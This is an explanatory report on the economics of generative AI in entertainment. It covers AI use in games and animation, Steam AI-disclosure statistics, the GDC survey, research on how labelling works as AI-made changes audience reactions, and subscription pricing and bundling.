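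Among big-budget productions, animation is the most likely to become much cheaper. It needs no sets, locations or filmed actors, and audiences don't expect its characters to look real. Morgan Stanley cites an animated film that took a major studio about five years and $250 million to make. If *Later Journey to the West* is a fair guide, AI could remove most of the cost of drawing and rendering such a film, though the studio would still pay for star voices and marketing.

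## Can games be generated, and what has that done to the games business?

Generated video only has to look right, but a game also has to respond to whatever the player does, under rules that hold for the whole session. Most developers who use AI avoid this problem by using it before release, to make art, sound or code for a game that then runs like any other. A few games use a model during play to write dialogue or stories. World models go furthest and generate every frame as the player moves, with no conventional game underneath.

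### Making ordinary games with AI

In ordinary development, AI lowers the cost of making the first copy of a game and adds nothing to the cost of serving each player. A developer asks an image model for a texture or a coding agent for an inventory system, checks the result and builds it into the game. The savings vary widely from game to game. A solo developer mainly saves months of their own time. A big studio can spend more than $200 million on a game, mostly to pay hundreds of people whose jobs AI can do only in part.

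The solo developer of *Bahast*, a fantasy role-playing game, wrote on its store page that releasing the game in a reasonable time would have been "nearly impossible" without AI. Other developers didn't believe the claim, according to GamesRadar+'s *Devs don't buy Steam disclosure claiming gen AI was a necessity*, and one replied that they were unemployed and still made all their art by hand.

Some professionals have automated much more. *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI's real impact* (Feld, 2026) reports that Humble, who runs the studio Megastructure, has agents write features, many other agents test them, and an automated system release each new build. The software that coordinates this took six months to create. Dicken, formerly head of AI at the publisher Take-Two, thought AI helped developers avoid mistakes but that original ideas still came from people. Agents can report crashes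 but are poor judges of whether a level is fun, and the panel's moderator described a team that had left so much playtesting to them that nobody had looked at the game.

### Characters that answer back

A game can generate a character's reply during play by sending a language model a description of the character, a summary of recent events and the player's words. The model returns a line of dialogue and sometimes requests an action, such as opening a gate. The game can carry out only the actions its developers have programmed, so a character may promise to start a rebellion that the game cannot show.

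Developers also can't check in advance every line an AI character will say. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its shooting game *Fortnite*. The character used Google's Gemini model to answer players in an imitation of James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic released a fix the same day.

Generating text is cheap enough for many games. Suppose a player has 60 exchanges an hour, and the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100 in each. With a small model priced at 10 cents per million tokens read and 40 cents per million written, an hour of play costs 1.4 cents. With a large model priced at $3 and $15, it costs 45 cents, or $22.50 for someone who plays for 50 hours. Some games, such as the life simulator *inZOI*, can run a small model on the player's graphics card. That removes the developer's bill for generating text but excludes people with weaker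 computers.

### Worlds generated frame by frame

A world model predicts the next video frame from the previous ones and the player's latest input. If the player presses left, it generates a frame in which the view has moved left, adds that frame to its recent history and repeats the process 20 or more times a second. It learns from video of games or the real world, along with the actions people took, which can sometimes be inferred from the video.

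In 2024 Google researchers trained a model called GameNGen on recordings of the 1993 shooter *Doom*. It generated the game at 20 frames a second on a single AI chip, and people shown very short clips could barely tell them from the real game. But it had access to only about the last three seconds of play. Google's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a text description, runs it at 24 frames a second and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Project Genie, the version Google opened to some subscribers in January 2026, limited each world to 60 seconds.

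Memory is the main difficulty. A conventional game stores whether a door is locked and how many lives the player has left. A pure world model has only its memory of earlier frames, so a room can change once the player has left it, and a score can drift. An hour of play at 24 frames a second takes 86,400 frames, each of which can add to the errors in the one before. Google reported that Genie 3 also allowed a narrow range of actions and struggled with several independent characters in the same world.

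World models are also expensive to run because the provider has to generate every player's view separately. In most online games, each player's device renders the graphics, and one server can support many players.

| What the model generates | Assumption | Computing cost per hour of play |
|---|---|---|
| nothing during play | developers use AI only before release | none |
| dialogue, small model | 60 exchanges an hour | 1.4 cents |
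| dialogue, large model | 60 exchanges an hour | 45 cents |
| every frame | one chip per player, rented at $2 an hour | $2 |

Google hasn't published Genie's running cost, and a detailed world may need more than one chip. For comparison, a $70 game played for 50 hours brings in $1.40 an hour before the store takes its share. Roblox, a platform of games made by its users, took in $4.4 billion in 2024 for 73.5 billion hours of play, or six cents an hour. If computing for generated play costs $2 an hour, it would have to become more than 30 times cheaper just to match what Roblox collects.

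### The fall in games shares

Google opened Project Genie to American subscribers of its $250-a-month AI plan on 29 January 2026. The next day shares in Unity, which sells software that many studios use to build games, fell by about 24%. Roblox lost about 13% and Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, about 8%. Investors seem to have feared that people would soon generate games without these companies.

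The fear has not come true so far. Only 3% of the Steam games that disclose AI use generate anything during play. That is about 1% of all games released on Steam in 2026, and many of them probably generate only text. Take-Two and Roblox both reported strong growth within a week of the fall, but those results covered late 2025, so they couldn't have shown any effect of Genie.

Share prices reflect profits many years ahead, so ten months isn't long enough to settle the matter. But the cheap games that have boomed since January are conventional ones, which still need an engine to run on. The boom could even bring Unity more customers, unless coding agents make it easy to do without a commercial engine.

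### Where "nearly half of Steam games" comes from

Steam, the largest store for PC games, has had a flood of new games, and the share disclosing AI use rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. The widely quoted October 2026 figure comes from a Reddit user who counted the AI flags in Steam's own data for about 63,600 games released since January 2024. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、26年10月は「約半数」が開示* (松本, 2026) gives the fullest account of this count.

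SteamDB and GaugeDB give similar results. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* reports SteamDB's numbers. GaugeDB's numbers come from its *Steam games with AI disclosures*, which leaves out adult-only games and those without a public store page.

| Year of release | Reddit count | SteamDB | GaugeDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13.2% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 24.0% | 22.1% | 20.1% |
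| 2026 so far | 40.1% | 41.7% | 41.0% |

Since January 2024, Valve, which owns Steam, has required developers to describe their use of AI on a form, and the description appears on the game's store page. If a model generates content during play, developers must also explain how they stop it from producing anything illegal. Engadget's *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos* reports that Valve now exempts "efficiency gains". McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, reports that developers have not had to disclose AI coding tools since January 2026.

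A game whose code came entirely from a model therefore needs no label if people made everything that players see and hear. Developers may also hide their use of AI to avoid a backlash. For both reasons, the count understates AI use, but it greatly overstates the number of fully AI-generated games. Of the games with a disclosure, 63% used AI for art, 30% for text or translation, 21% for music and 7% for voices. Another 8% used it only on the store page. The label also covers expensive productions such as *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*.

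Most of the recent growth in releases comes from games with an AI label. SteamDB counted 16,493 games without the label in 2025 and 17,243 in the first eleven months of 2026. Games with the label rose from 4,677 to 12,311 over the same periods, about nine-tenths of the total increase. In GaugeDB's figures, the proportion is about three-quarters. As with music on Deezer, AI seems to have added to what people release, though some of the unlabelled games surely contain AI code.

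AI explains less of the earlier growth. *Is building games faster really better?* (2026), a post on the forum of the Godot game engine, attributes the increase of 4,487 releases in 2024 to AI, because releases had grown by between 1,000 and 1,800 a year from 2019 to 2023. But only 2,215 of the games released in 2024 disclosed using AI. Even if none of those games would have existed without AI, they would account for less than half of the increase.

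### Few players, slightly lower ratings

Games that disclose AI use attract fewer players. In the Reddit count, they made up 47% of 2026 releases with fewer than ten reviews, but 14% of those with at least 1,000. A game with a disclosure was about a quarter as likely as one without to have reached 1,000 reviews. Part of the gap comes from timing, because these games' share of releases rose during the year and they have had less time on average to collect reviews, but marketing budgets probably explain more of it.

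Ratings differ less. Among games with at least 50 reviews, those with an AI disclosure averaged 77% positive reviews, and the rest averaged 83%. The comparison leaves out games that almost nobody played, which are probably worse. It could also exaggerate the difference in quality, since some players give games bad reviews for containing AI.

Most new releases on Steam attract very few players. Alinea Analytics examined 11,127 games, demos and add-ons that launched there in one month of 2026, and 83% never had more than ten people playing at once, GamesRadar+ reports. The figure for full games alone is probably lower, because people play add-ons inside the main game and demos are short-lived. According to the Godot post, the growth in releases has also been mainly among what Valve calls "limited games", which haven't sold enough to unlock all of Steam's features.

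Even games that nobody plays can make other games harder to find. Valve runs Next Fest, an event where players try demos of upcoming games. Marc Wilkinson of Valve said the event shows demos completely at random for the first two days to give everyone a fair chance and stop developers from gaming the rankings, but admitted that this also gives bad games exposure (薯泥, 2026, *Valve承認Steam AI垃圾遊戲氾濫但解方還在想 暫不限制開發者上架*).

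For those two days, Next Fest works much like the economists' search model, in which a buyer looks at a random title. The October 2026 event had more than 7,000 demos, up from roughly 3,000 a year earlier, so unless players looked at more demos, the average demo got less than half as much attention. After the two days, recommendations are personalised, and players seem to be fairly good at avoiding AI games. Bea, in *Weird Multiplayer Games Won Out Over Generative AI Slop*, judged from Steam's list of the top 50 demos in October 2025 that AI was less popular with players than with developers.

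Valve has since postponed the February 2027 event, according to mobiFlip's *Valve bestätigt massives KI-Problem bei Steam* (2026). In its statement, Valve attributed the decision to a wider decline in quality for developers and players but didn't mention AI, as Plunkett (2026) points out in *Valve Unwilling To Mention Enormous AI-Generated Elephant In Room*. In October, Valve had said it would improve recommendations and not restrict which tools developers use.

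Steam charges $100 to list a game and refunds the fee once the game has earned $1,000. The independent store itch.io charges nothing. Between August and the end of October 2026, the number of game pages created on itch.io each day doubled to about 6,000, but downloads and purchases did not double. Steam was releasing about 90 games a day at the time. Itch.io has introduced a filter for AI games and is removing low-quality ones.

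### What game workers told GDC

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a trade event, surveys the industry every year. It used to publish the results in January, but GDC's *State of the Game Industry* (2026) came out in November. According to Takahashi (2026), in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*, the survey covers about 2,600 people in 69 countries, 12% more people than the previous one. Respondents include executives, marketers and investors as well as people who make games. They chose to take part, so they are not a random sample, and 63% live in the United States.

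GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year* reports that 40% of game developers surveyed use generative AI at work, up from 36%. The survey's wider range of countries explains little of the rise. Use was 44% outside the United States, which implies about 38% inside it, so even a large change in the share of respondents from the United States would move the total by less than a percentage point.

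| Group | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Everyone surveyed | 40% |
| Men | 45% |
| Women | 33% |
| Working on free-to-play games | 58% |
| At mobile-only studios | 70% |
| Working on independent or premium games | under a third |

Game industry workers who use AI mostly use it for work that players don't see. They use it for research and brainstorming (73%), summaries and data analysis (62%), writing or debugging code (56%) and proofreading (42%). Only 22% use it for concept art and 8% for final art or other assets. Of these workers, 57% use AI every day, according to IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026).

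If 8% of the respondents who use AI make final assets with it, that is about 3% of everyone surveyed. Yet half of new Steam games disclose AI use, mostly for art. A game gets the label even if only one person on the team used AI, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Many of these games probably come from hobbyists and newcomers whom a trade survey doesn't reach.

The figure is much higher for studios. A research firm interviewed 101 studio leaders and found that 94% of studios use AI, though over half said it wasn't deeply embedded in production, according to VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026). The two results are compatible. If each person independently had a 40% chance of using AI, 92% of five-person teams would include at least one user.

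Company policies vary too. In GDC's survey, 23% of respondents said their company bans AI and another 11% said theirs discourages it (Haddick, 2026, *Over A Third Of Game Developers Have Lost A Job*). At the largest studios, 27% felt encouraged or pressured to use AI, compared with 9% at independent ones (林, 2026, *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI*).

Opinion among survey respondents has turned sharply against AI. In 2024, 21% thought it was good for the games industry, 18% thought it was bad and 57% had mixed views. Now 8% think it is good, 55% think it is bad and 35% have mixed views. Among people who test games or support players, 76% think it is bad. Respondents worry about copyright, being replaced and losing their own skills.

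Of the game developers surveyed, 34% had lost a job through layoffs in the past two years (39% in the United States and 26% elsewhere). GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years* reports that 68% of them were laid off in the last 12 months, which is about 23% of everyone surveyed. The comparable figure in the 2025 report was 11%. Of those laid off, 54% had not found another job, and 27% of those still looking had sent at least 100 applications.

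These numbers probably overstate layoffs across the industry, because Americans are overrepresented and people who have lost a job may be more willing to answer. They also don't show that AI caused the layoffs. Studios began cutting jobs heavily in 2022 and 2023, after hiring too many people during the pandemic and before AI could do much of the work.

### Why a cheap game rarely replaces a favourite

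Many of the most profitable games are hard to replace because much of their value lies outside the code and art. A multiplayer game, for example, also needs people to play it. A perfect copy of a popular five-against-five game can fill at most one match at a time if it never has more than ten people online. It needs existing players to attract new ones, and no model can generate them, although computer-controlled opponents can help at the start.

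Popular games also keep changing. Developers add maps and characters for years, remove unfair tactics and ban cheats, so a copy is out of date within weeks unless somebody maintains it. Someone who has spent $500 on *Fortnite* costumes can't take them to a rival game, so even a free copy would have to be good enough to justify leaving them behind.

Getting the difficulty right takes work, even in a single-player game. A good puzzle is hard but solvable, and designers adjust it by watching people fail. Competitive games need the same rules for every player, which a world model that generates each frame as it goes can't yet guarantee.

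Valve's figures suggest how strong these advantages are. In 2024 Steam users spent only 15% of their playing time on games released that year and 37% on games at least eight years old. Cheap new titles therefore compete mainly with other new releases. Short single-player games and simple mobile games are easier to replace, particularly free-to-play ones. Small developers also face clones, since a rival can copy a good idea from a demo and release its version before the original is finished. In October 2026 an engineer confirmed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now restricts requests to recreate existing games.

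### Why Roblox could gain

Cheap game creation could help a platform like Roblox, whose users make its games. Roblox gives them free tools, hosts their games and takes a share of what players spend in them. It paid creators $923 million in 2024. Creators bear the cost of flops while Roblox collects from every hit, so it benefits when more people make games. Players can join a new game for free and keep the same friends and currency, which removes some of the obstacles that protect older games elsewhere.

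*Grow a Garden* was cheap to start but much more expensive to keep popular. A teenager built the first version in about three days, and in June 2025 more than 21 million people were playing it at once. By then, an experienced studio had joined and was adding new material every week. Roblox has released its own AI model for generating 3D objects, and it has a stronger reason than Take-Two to make such tools free.

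More games also give Roblox more to check, which is a serious expense on a platform with so many children, and its recommendation system, like Steam's, has to sort through a large number of new games. Creators may gain less than the platform does. On Roblox they earn mostly from purchases inside their own games, much as YouTubers earn from their own videos. *Fortnite* instead puts 40% of its revenue from certain sales into a fund and divides it among its own and outside creators according to how much people play their games. This works like a music service's royalty pool, so hours spent in AI-made games can reduce everyone else's share.

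## Do audiences care whether a person made it?

Few people stream fully AI-generated songs, and games that disclose AI use attract fewer players, but this doesn't prove that audiences object to AI, because many of these works had no marketing and some are bad. Surveys show what people say about AI works, blind comparisons show which works they prefer when they don't know who made them, and labelling experiments show how much being told changes their opinion. People object to AI much more strongly in surveys than in experiments, especially experiments where they have to spend their own money.

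### What people say

The research company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, which published the results in November 2026. Wendel reports that 80% want labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Among the 6,672 who use streaming services, 61% would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier, while 41% would like to filter it out. How much of the work a person does also matters. If their favourite artist created a whole track with little human involvement, 54% of respondents would find that unacceptable, but 45% would accept the artist using AI to produce, mix or master one.

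Many people don't notice AI music in their own collections. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks, but 57% of Deezer's new subscribers had at least one. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of streaming users would have AI music without realising it, though the groups may well differ.

Young filmgoers seem at least as wary. *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a 22-year-old who spotted an AI-generated animated scene in Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* and found it "really off-putting". Roth's admission that the film used AI drew heavy criticism on social media. In a survey by the research firm NRG, nearly two-thirds of Generation Z respondents (now aged roughly 14 to 29) thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, according to Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*.

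For games, *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) analyses 508,192 Steam reviews to compare games that disclose generative AI with games that use procedural generation, an older technique in which developers write rules for assembling levels automatically. Players recommended the AI games less often, and many took AI use as a sign that the developer had invested little in the game. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, also found more criticism of AI in negative reviews of games with a disclosure. But the AI games may simply be worse, and players who were disappointed for other reasons may blame AI because they saw the label.

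In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they were not asked to actually pay.

### What people choose without labels

Most general readers prefer AI writing to work by trained writers, at least in short excerpts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates and students of leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 award-winning authors in up to 450 words. Language models from 2024 did the same task, first with only a prompt and then, for 30 of the authors, after further training on the author's complete works. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated members of the public compared unlabelled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and picked the better one. The trained writers never judged their own work. The percentages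 in the first column are approximate conversions of the paper's odds ratios for the prompted models.

| Readers | Chose AI for writing quality, prompt only | Chose AI after training on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | about 27% | 58% |
| General readers | about 57% | 70% |

The extra training and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the writers would have charged for a novel. That figure leaves out the human work of turning raw text into a novel, and readers can tell little from 450 words about whether a plot holds together. General readers also agreed very little on which excerpts were better. According to *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), many expert writers who learned that they had preferred AI text no longer felt sure they could recognise good human writing.

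Even in a blind test, people may be choosing what they believe to be human work. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 94.1% of the listeners who preferred an AI-generated calm track thought that a person had composed it, as did 63.2% of those who preferred an AI-generated upbeat track. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) similarly finds that people who love an AI-generated picture tend to think a human made it. Believing that a human made a work may lead people to like it, or the reverse may be true. To find out which, researchers have to label works as human-made or AI-generated at random.

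### What labels change

The largest set of labelling experiments found that people rate writing slightly but persistently lower when they are told AI wrote it. Between March 2023 and June 2024, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 people rated short pieces of writing by ChatGPT. Some participants were told that AI had written the piece, while others believed a person had. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Presenting the AI as more human did not reliably reduce this penalty. The published paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, reports that the penalty also applies when readers believe a person wrote the piece with AI's help, and links it to a sense that the writing is less authentic.

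Smaller experiments can easily miss an effect of this size. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 readers one of two AI-written stories of about 200 words. On a seven-point scale, readers rated the stories 4.72 on average with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label. This 4% gap was not statistically significant, but it is close to the 6.2% gap in the larger study. Readers typically guessed that the story took 148 minutes to write if they thought a person wrote it and six minutes if they thought AI did. Those who guessed longer times enjoyed the story more, whatever its label.

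Authorship labels can change which text people choose as well as how they rate it. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story in 99 ways, and the other was by GPT-4. Without labels, people chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time. Correct labels removed this small lead, lowering the figure to 47.8%, while swapped labels raised it to 61.5%. Part of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation, because the label named him.

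In music, the effect of crediting AI seems to depend on genre. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews an earlier study in which naming an AI composer lowered people's liking for classical music but not for electronic music, perhaps because listeners expect electronic music to sound artificial. *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias* (Hedrih, 2025) covers a Singapore study in which listeners reported more positive emotions when AI-generated pop songs were labeled as AI-made than when they were labeled as human-made.

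Labelling music as AI can also change how people experience it. In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) ran two experiments with 399 American participants to study the stories that people imagine as they listen to instrumental pieces. Pieces labelled as AI prompted fewer and less engaging stories, even when a person had composed them, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. This might matter much less for background music than for a song that someone hopes to love for years.

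### What people pay

People can rate a story lower when they think AI wrote it and still pay about as much to read it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a GPT-4 story. Half were told that Jason Brown, an acclaimed author, had written it, and the rest were told it was by ChatGPT. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. A random draw decided the price, so they could not gain by understating or exaggerating their bids. The AI label lowered quality ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, but bids differed by only 0.2 cents, or 1.1%. Even among the 36.6% who said they would pay more for human writing, the label made no significant difference to bids.

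This result is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. In the same data, readers bid 4.8 cents more for each standard deviation increase in their quality rating. At that rate, the AI label should have lowered bids by only about 1.3 cents, which is probably too little to detect with 654 people. Participants also bid halfway through the story, when they already wanted to know the ending. The label could have a larger effect on whether people start reading.

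Buyers in an experimental market paid more for AI-designed games than for human-designed ones, even when labels showed which were which. *Creative destruction* (2026) finds that they valued the AI-designed games 6.8 cents more without labels and 6.0 cents more with them. The difference between the two premiums is not statistically significant, but its margin of error is about six cents, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable label effect.

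Music listeners, by contrast, did penalise AI. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) compares human and AI songs in pop and electronic dance music. According to the underlying paper, *When Music is Made by AI* (2026), the 1,248 participants slightly preferred the AI songs when they did not know the origin, and were willing to pay about the same for both. When they were told a song was made by AI, they were willing to pay less for it, mainly if they were pop listeners.

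One possible reason for the difference is that pop fans often follow a singer as well as the songs, while a simple game has no visible author. If so, AI will have more trouble winning over people who care about the maker than people who want to pass the time.

### When makers hide their use of AI

If a label costs a maker some of the audience's goodwill, the maker has a reason to leave it off. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model this choice on a platform that keeps a share r of revenue. A human work has quality 1 and costs c to make. An AI work has quality v and costs δc, where δ is less than 1. Audiences value a work labelled as AI at only a fraction f of its quality. This fraction differs between creators, and might be high for background music and low for a memoir. A creator can expect to earn:

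- from human work: (1 − r) − c
- from AI work, disclosed: (1 − r)fv − δc
- from AI work, hidden: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Here β is the chance that the platform detects hidden AI use. Detection multiplies the work's value v by f, because people now know it is AI, and again by k, because the creator hid it. The platform also imposes a penalty p. An undetected AI work earns the full v.

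The next table uses the paper's illustrative values (r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8) and assumes that AI work is as good as human work at half the cost. Creators' values of f are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Platform's rule | Make human work | Use AI without disclosing it | Use AI and disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 40% | 60% | none |
| Duty to disclose, no penalty | 51% | 26% | 23% |
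| Duty to disclose, penalty of 0.11 | 64% | none | 36% |

Without a penalty, creators whose audiences barely mind AI (f above 0.77) disclose it, because they lose little by doing so. Those whose audiences mind a great deal (f below 0.51) avoid AI, because they would lose too much if detected. The creators in between use AI without disclosing it and risk detection. A penalty worth 11% of the value of a human work is enough to stop them, but it leaves creators' total profit 11% lower than with no disclosure rule. Wu and colleagues show that mandatory disclosure always lowers that total. The platform gains from the rule only when AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate.

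Creators who hide their use of AI free-ride on the trust that audiences place in human-made works. In the middle row of the table, 17% of the works without a label are AI works that escaped detection. An audience that knew this would value every unlabelled work about 6% less, and human makers would bear most of the loss even though they had hidden nothing. The model does not include this effect, because its audiences always assume an unlabelled work is human-made and its creators do not compete with one another.

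There is some evidence that suspicion spreads to human work. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real or an AI-generated photograph. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. People who believed a photograph was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. Some may have believed this because they already distrusted the outlet, and people may care more about authenticity in news than in entertainment.

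Hiding AI use may also be easier than the model assumes. In the test with trained writers, Pangram, the detector used in the studies of Kindle books, identified 97% of the excerpts from AI models that were only prompted, but only 3% of those from models trained further on an author's books. Exposure can still be costly for a publisher. Friedrichsen and colleagues mention that Hachette withdrew a horror novel in March 2026 after concerns that AI had helped to write it.

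### Who could charge more for human work?

*Dream machine* predicts that "human-made" will become a luxury label, as "hand-made" did after industrialisation. Abel and Johnson draw the same comparison. Hand-made furniture sells at a premium, but factories make most of the furniture people buy.

A higher price per copy helps authors in proportion to their sales, so only those who already sell well could live on it. Nobody has reliably measured how much more readers would pay for a novel written by a person, but suppose it is 6%, the same size as the ratings penalty. On a $5 e-book that is 30 cents. An author who sells 500 copies would receive at most $150 extra. One who sells 90,000 would receive at most $27,000, roughly the cost of six months' work at average pay, the estimate used earlier for a novel.

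Unknown makers could gain more if the label brought them extra buyers. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, honest labels raised the human passages' share of choices from 44.7% to 52.2%, an increase of about 17%. The human author doesn't have to be famous for the effect to appear. The *Online Appendix* to the 16 experiments shows that in several of them the supposed human author was just "a participant in a prior study", and AI writing still received lower ratings. Young audiences are also open to unfamiliar people. In a 2026 survey of about 1,500 Americans aged 10 to 24, 39.8% would cast a new actor and 38.2% a known one (Nordqvist, 2026, *Young audiences favor new actors over influencers in UCLA survey*).

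The harder problem for an unknown maker is proving that a person made the work. Readers can meet a well-known novelist at a festival or look up the novelist's books from before 2022, but a newcomer can only claim to have written every word, and someone hiding AI use can make the same claim. Reliable certification would help newcomers most, because famous makers hardly need it. But a certified song on a flat-fee streaming service could earn more only from extra plays, not from a higher price.

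## What will people pay for, and who will collect it?

A music service charges the same fee however many songs it adds, so a large increase in titles doesn't automatically make entertainment cheaper. The effect on prices depends on how closely the new titles substitute for the works people already pay for, and on how sellers charge.

### When abundance lowers prices

Suppose two companies sell nearly identical tracks of calm piano music to video-makers, and one more copy costs each of them a cent. If one charges $5, the other can charge $4.90 and take every customer. The first then has reason to drop to $4.80, and the undercutting stops only near one cent, so neither company recovers what it spent on making its track. That prospect would have kept the second company out when a track cost thousands of dollars to record, but the company has little to lose by entering when a track costs two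 cents to make.

Even a company with no rivals couldn't charge much for a ready-made track, because its customers can generate their own. If generating one takes ten minutes and a video-maker values their time at $30 an hour, they won't pay more than about $5 for a ready-made one. Chinese microdrama contractors all sell much the same service, and their price per minute has already fallen by about three-quarters, almost to the cost of computing.

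A distinct work partly escapes this pressure. Suppose a reader values a favourite author's new novel at $12 and the best alternative at $9. If the alternative costs $5, it leaves the reader $4 better off, so the author can charge up to $8. In general, the highest price is

v − (w − q)

where v is the value of the work, w the value of the best alternative and q the price of that alternative. If AI supplies an equally good alternative free, the author's maximum falls to $3, although nobody has copied the novel. If the free book is worth only $2 to the reader, it changes nothing, because the $5 book is still the better alternative. The formula also assumes that the reader will pick only one of the books, and keen readers often buy both.

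### Have prices fallen?

Prices have mostly risen. The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026), show how US prices changed over the year to July 2026.

| Product | Change in price |
|---|---|
| Subscription and rental of video and video games | +13.4% |
| Recorded music and music subscriptions | +8.0% |
| Cable, satellite and live streaming television | +2.8% |
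| Cinema, theatre and concert tickets | +2.3% |
| Sports tickets | +2.1% |
| Recreational books | −1.2% |
| All goods and services | +3.4% |

The first row and the two ticket rows come from smaller samples than the rest, but other evidence also shows subscription prices rising. *Federal data underscores meteoric rise of streaming subscription prices in 2025* (Harding, 2026) reports that the index in the first row rose by 29% during 2025. *US inflation rises more than expected, raising likelihood of Fed rate hike* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that streaming services got more expensive again in October 2026.

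Netflix's standard plan cost $9.99 a month in 2016, or $14.13 in today's money, and has cost $19.99 since March 2026 (Persaud, 2026, *Here's How Much A Netflix Subscription Cost In 2016 Vs. 2026*). That is a rise of about 41% after inflation. The newer plan with advertisements costs $8.99, less than the standard plan cost ten years ago. *Every Streaming Cost Increase In 2026* (Rusak, 2026) also lists increases at Prime Video, Peacock and YouTube. YouTube raised the price of its ad-free subscription from $13.99 to $15.99, despite its enormous supply of free uploads.

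Ticket prices for films, theatre and concerts have risen by more than 41% since January 2016, according to Axios (2026). Persaud's inflation adjustment implies that prices in general rose about as much, so ticket prices have hardly changed in real terms.

Books are the exception, but their price index is volatile. It rose by 4.9% in July, so a month earlier books would have looked much cheaper. The index is probably a poor guide to the prices of self-published e-books, where AI text is most common. The official figures have no separate line for games that people buy outright. Nintendo charged $80 for *Mario Kart World* in 2025, when most big publishers charged no more than $70, while many other games are free to download.

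The media analyst Shapiro argues that what people pay per hour of entertainment has long been falling, though list prices don't show it. He estimates that traditional television earns 50% more per hour of viewing than Netflix and three times as much as YouTube. A CD, by his estimate, earned about ten times as much per hour as Spotify, which earns 4 to 8 cents an hour. The CD figure of 67 cents an hour assumes that people played a $10 disc 20 times, and it drops to 13 cents for a fan who played the disc 100 times.

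These estimates compare different products, so they don't contradict the official index. When people switch from cable to YouTube, the average price of an hour of viewing falls even if both services raise their prices. That switch began long before generative AI, and there is no clear sign yet that AI has lowered what people pay for the services they already use.

### Selling a whole catalogue

Subscriptions resist the pressure on prices partly because they bundle many works. Suppose a service has two shows and only two customers, Ana and Ben, who value the shows as follows.

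| | Crime series | Cooking show | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $8 | $3 | $11 |
| Ben | $3 | $8 | $11 |

If the service sells the shows separately, its best price is $8 each. Ana buys one, Ben buys the other, and the service takes $16. If it sells only the pair, it can charge $11 and take $22, and both customers get both shows. The pair brings in more because their tastes differ. If Ben had the same tastes as Ana, selling separately could also bring in $22.

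Bakos and Brynjolfsson show that the advantage of bundling grows with the number of works, because a person's high and low valuations average out. Suppose each person values each of 100 works at somewhere between nothing and $1, with every value equally likely. If the works are sold separately at 50 cents, half of people buy each one, and the seller takes $25 per person. If all 100 are sold as a bundle for $44.50, about 97% of people buy it, and the seller takes about $43 per person. Customers get many more works, but the value they keep after paying falls from $12.50 to about $5.50 on average. In the paper's model, the seller's share approaches the whole value as the bundle grows.

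Bundling can also reduce revenue. In one of the paper's examples, nine in ten people value each work at $10 and the rest at $1. Selling two works separately at $10 each brings in $18 per person. A $20 bundle brings in $16.20, because only 81% of people value both at $10. This may be one reason studios still sell their biggest films separately in cinemas before adding them to a subscription.

A large bundle also makes it harder to sell a single work. Suppose a subscriber values an independent film at $6, but the subscription already includes a similar film they value at $4. The independent producer can then charge at most $2. AI lets a service add adequate substitutes like this cheaply. *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1998) concludes that a big bundler can drive a competitor out of business and take much of the profit in new markets, which may discourage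 single-product firms from creating those markets.

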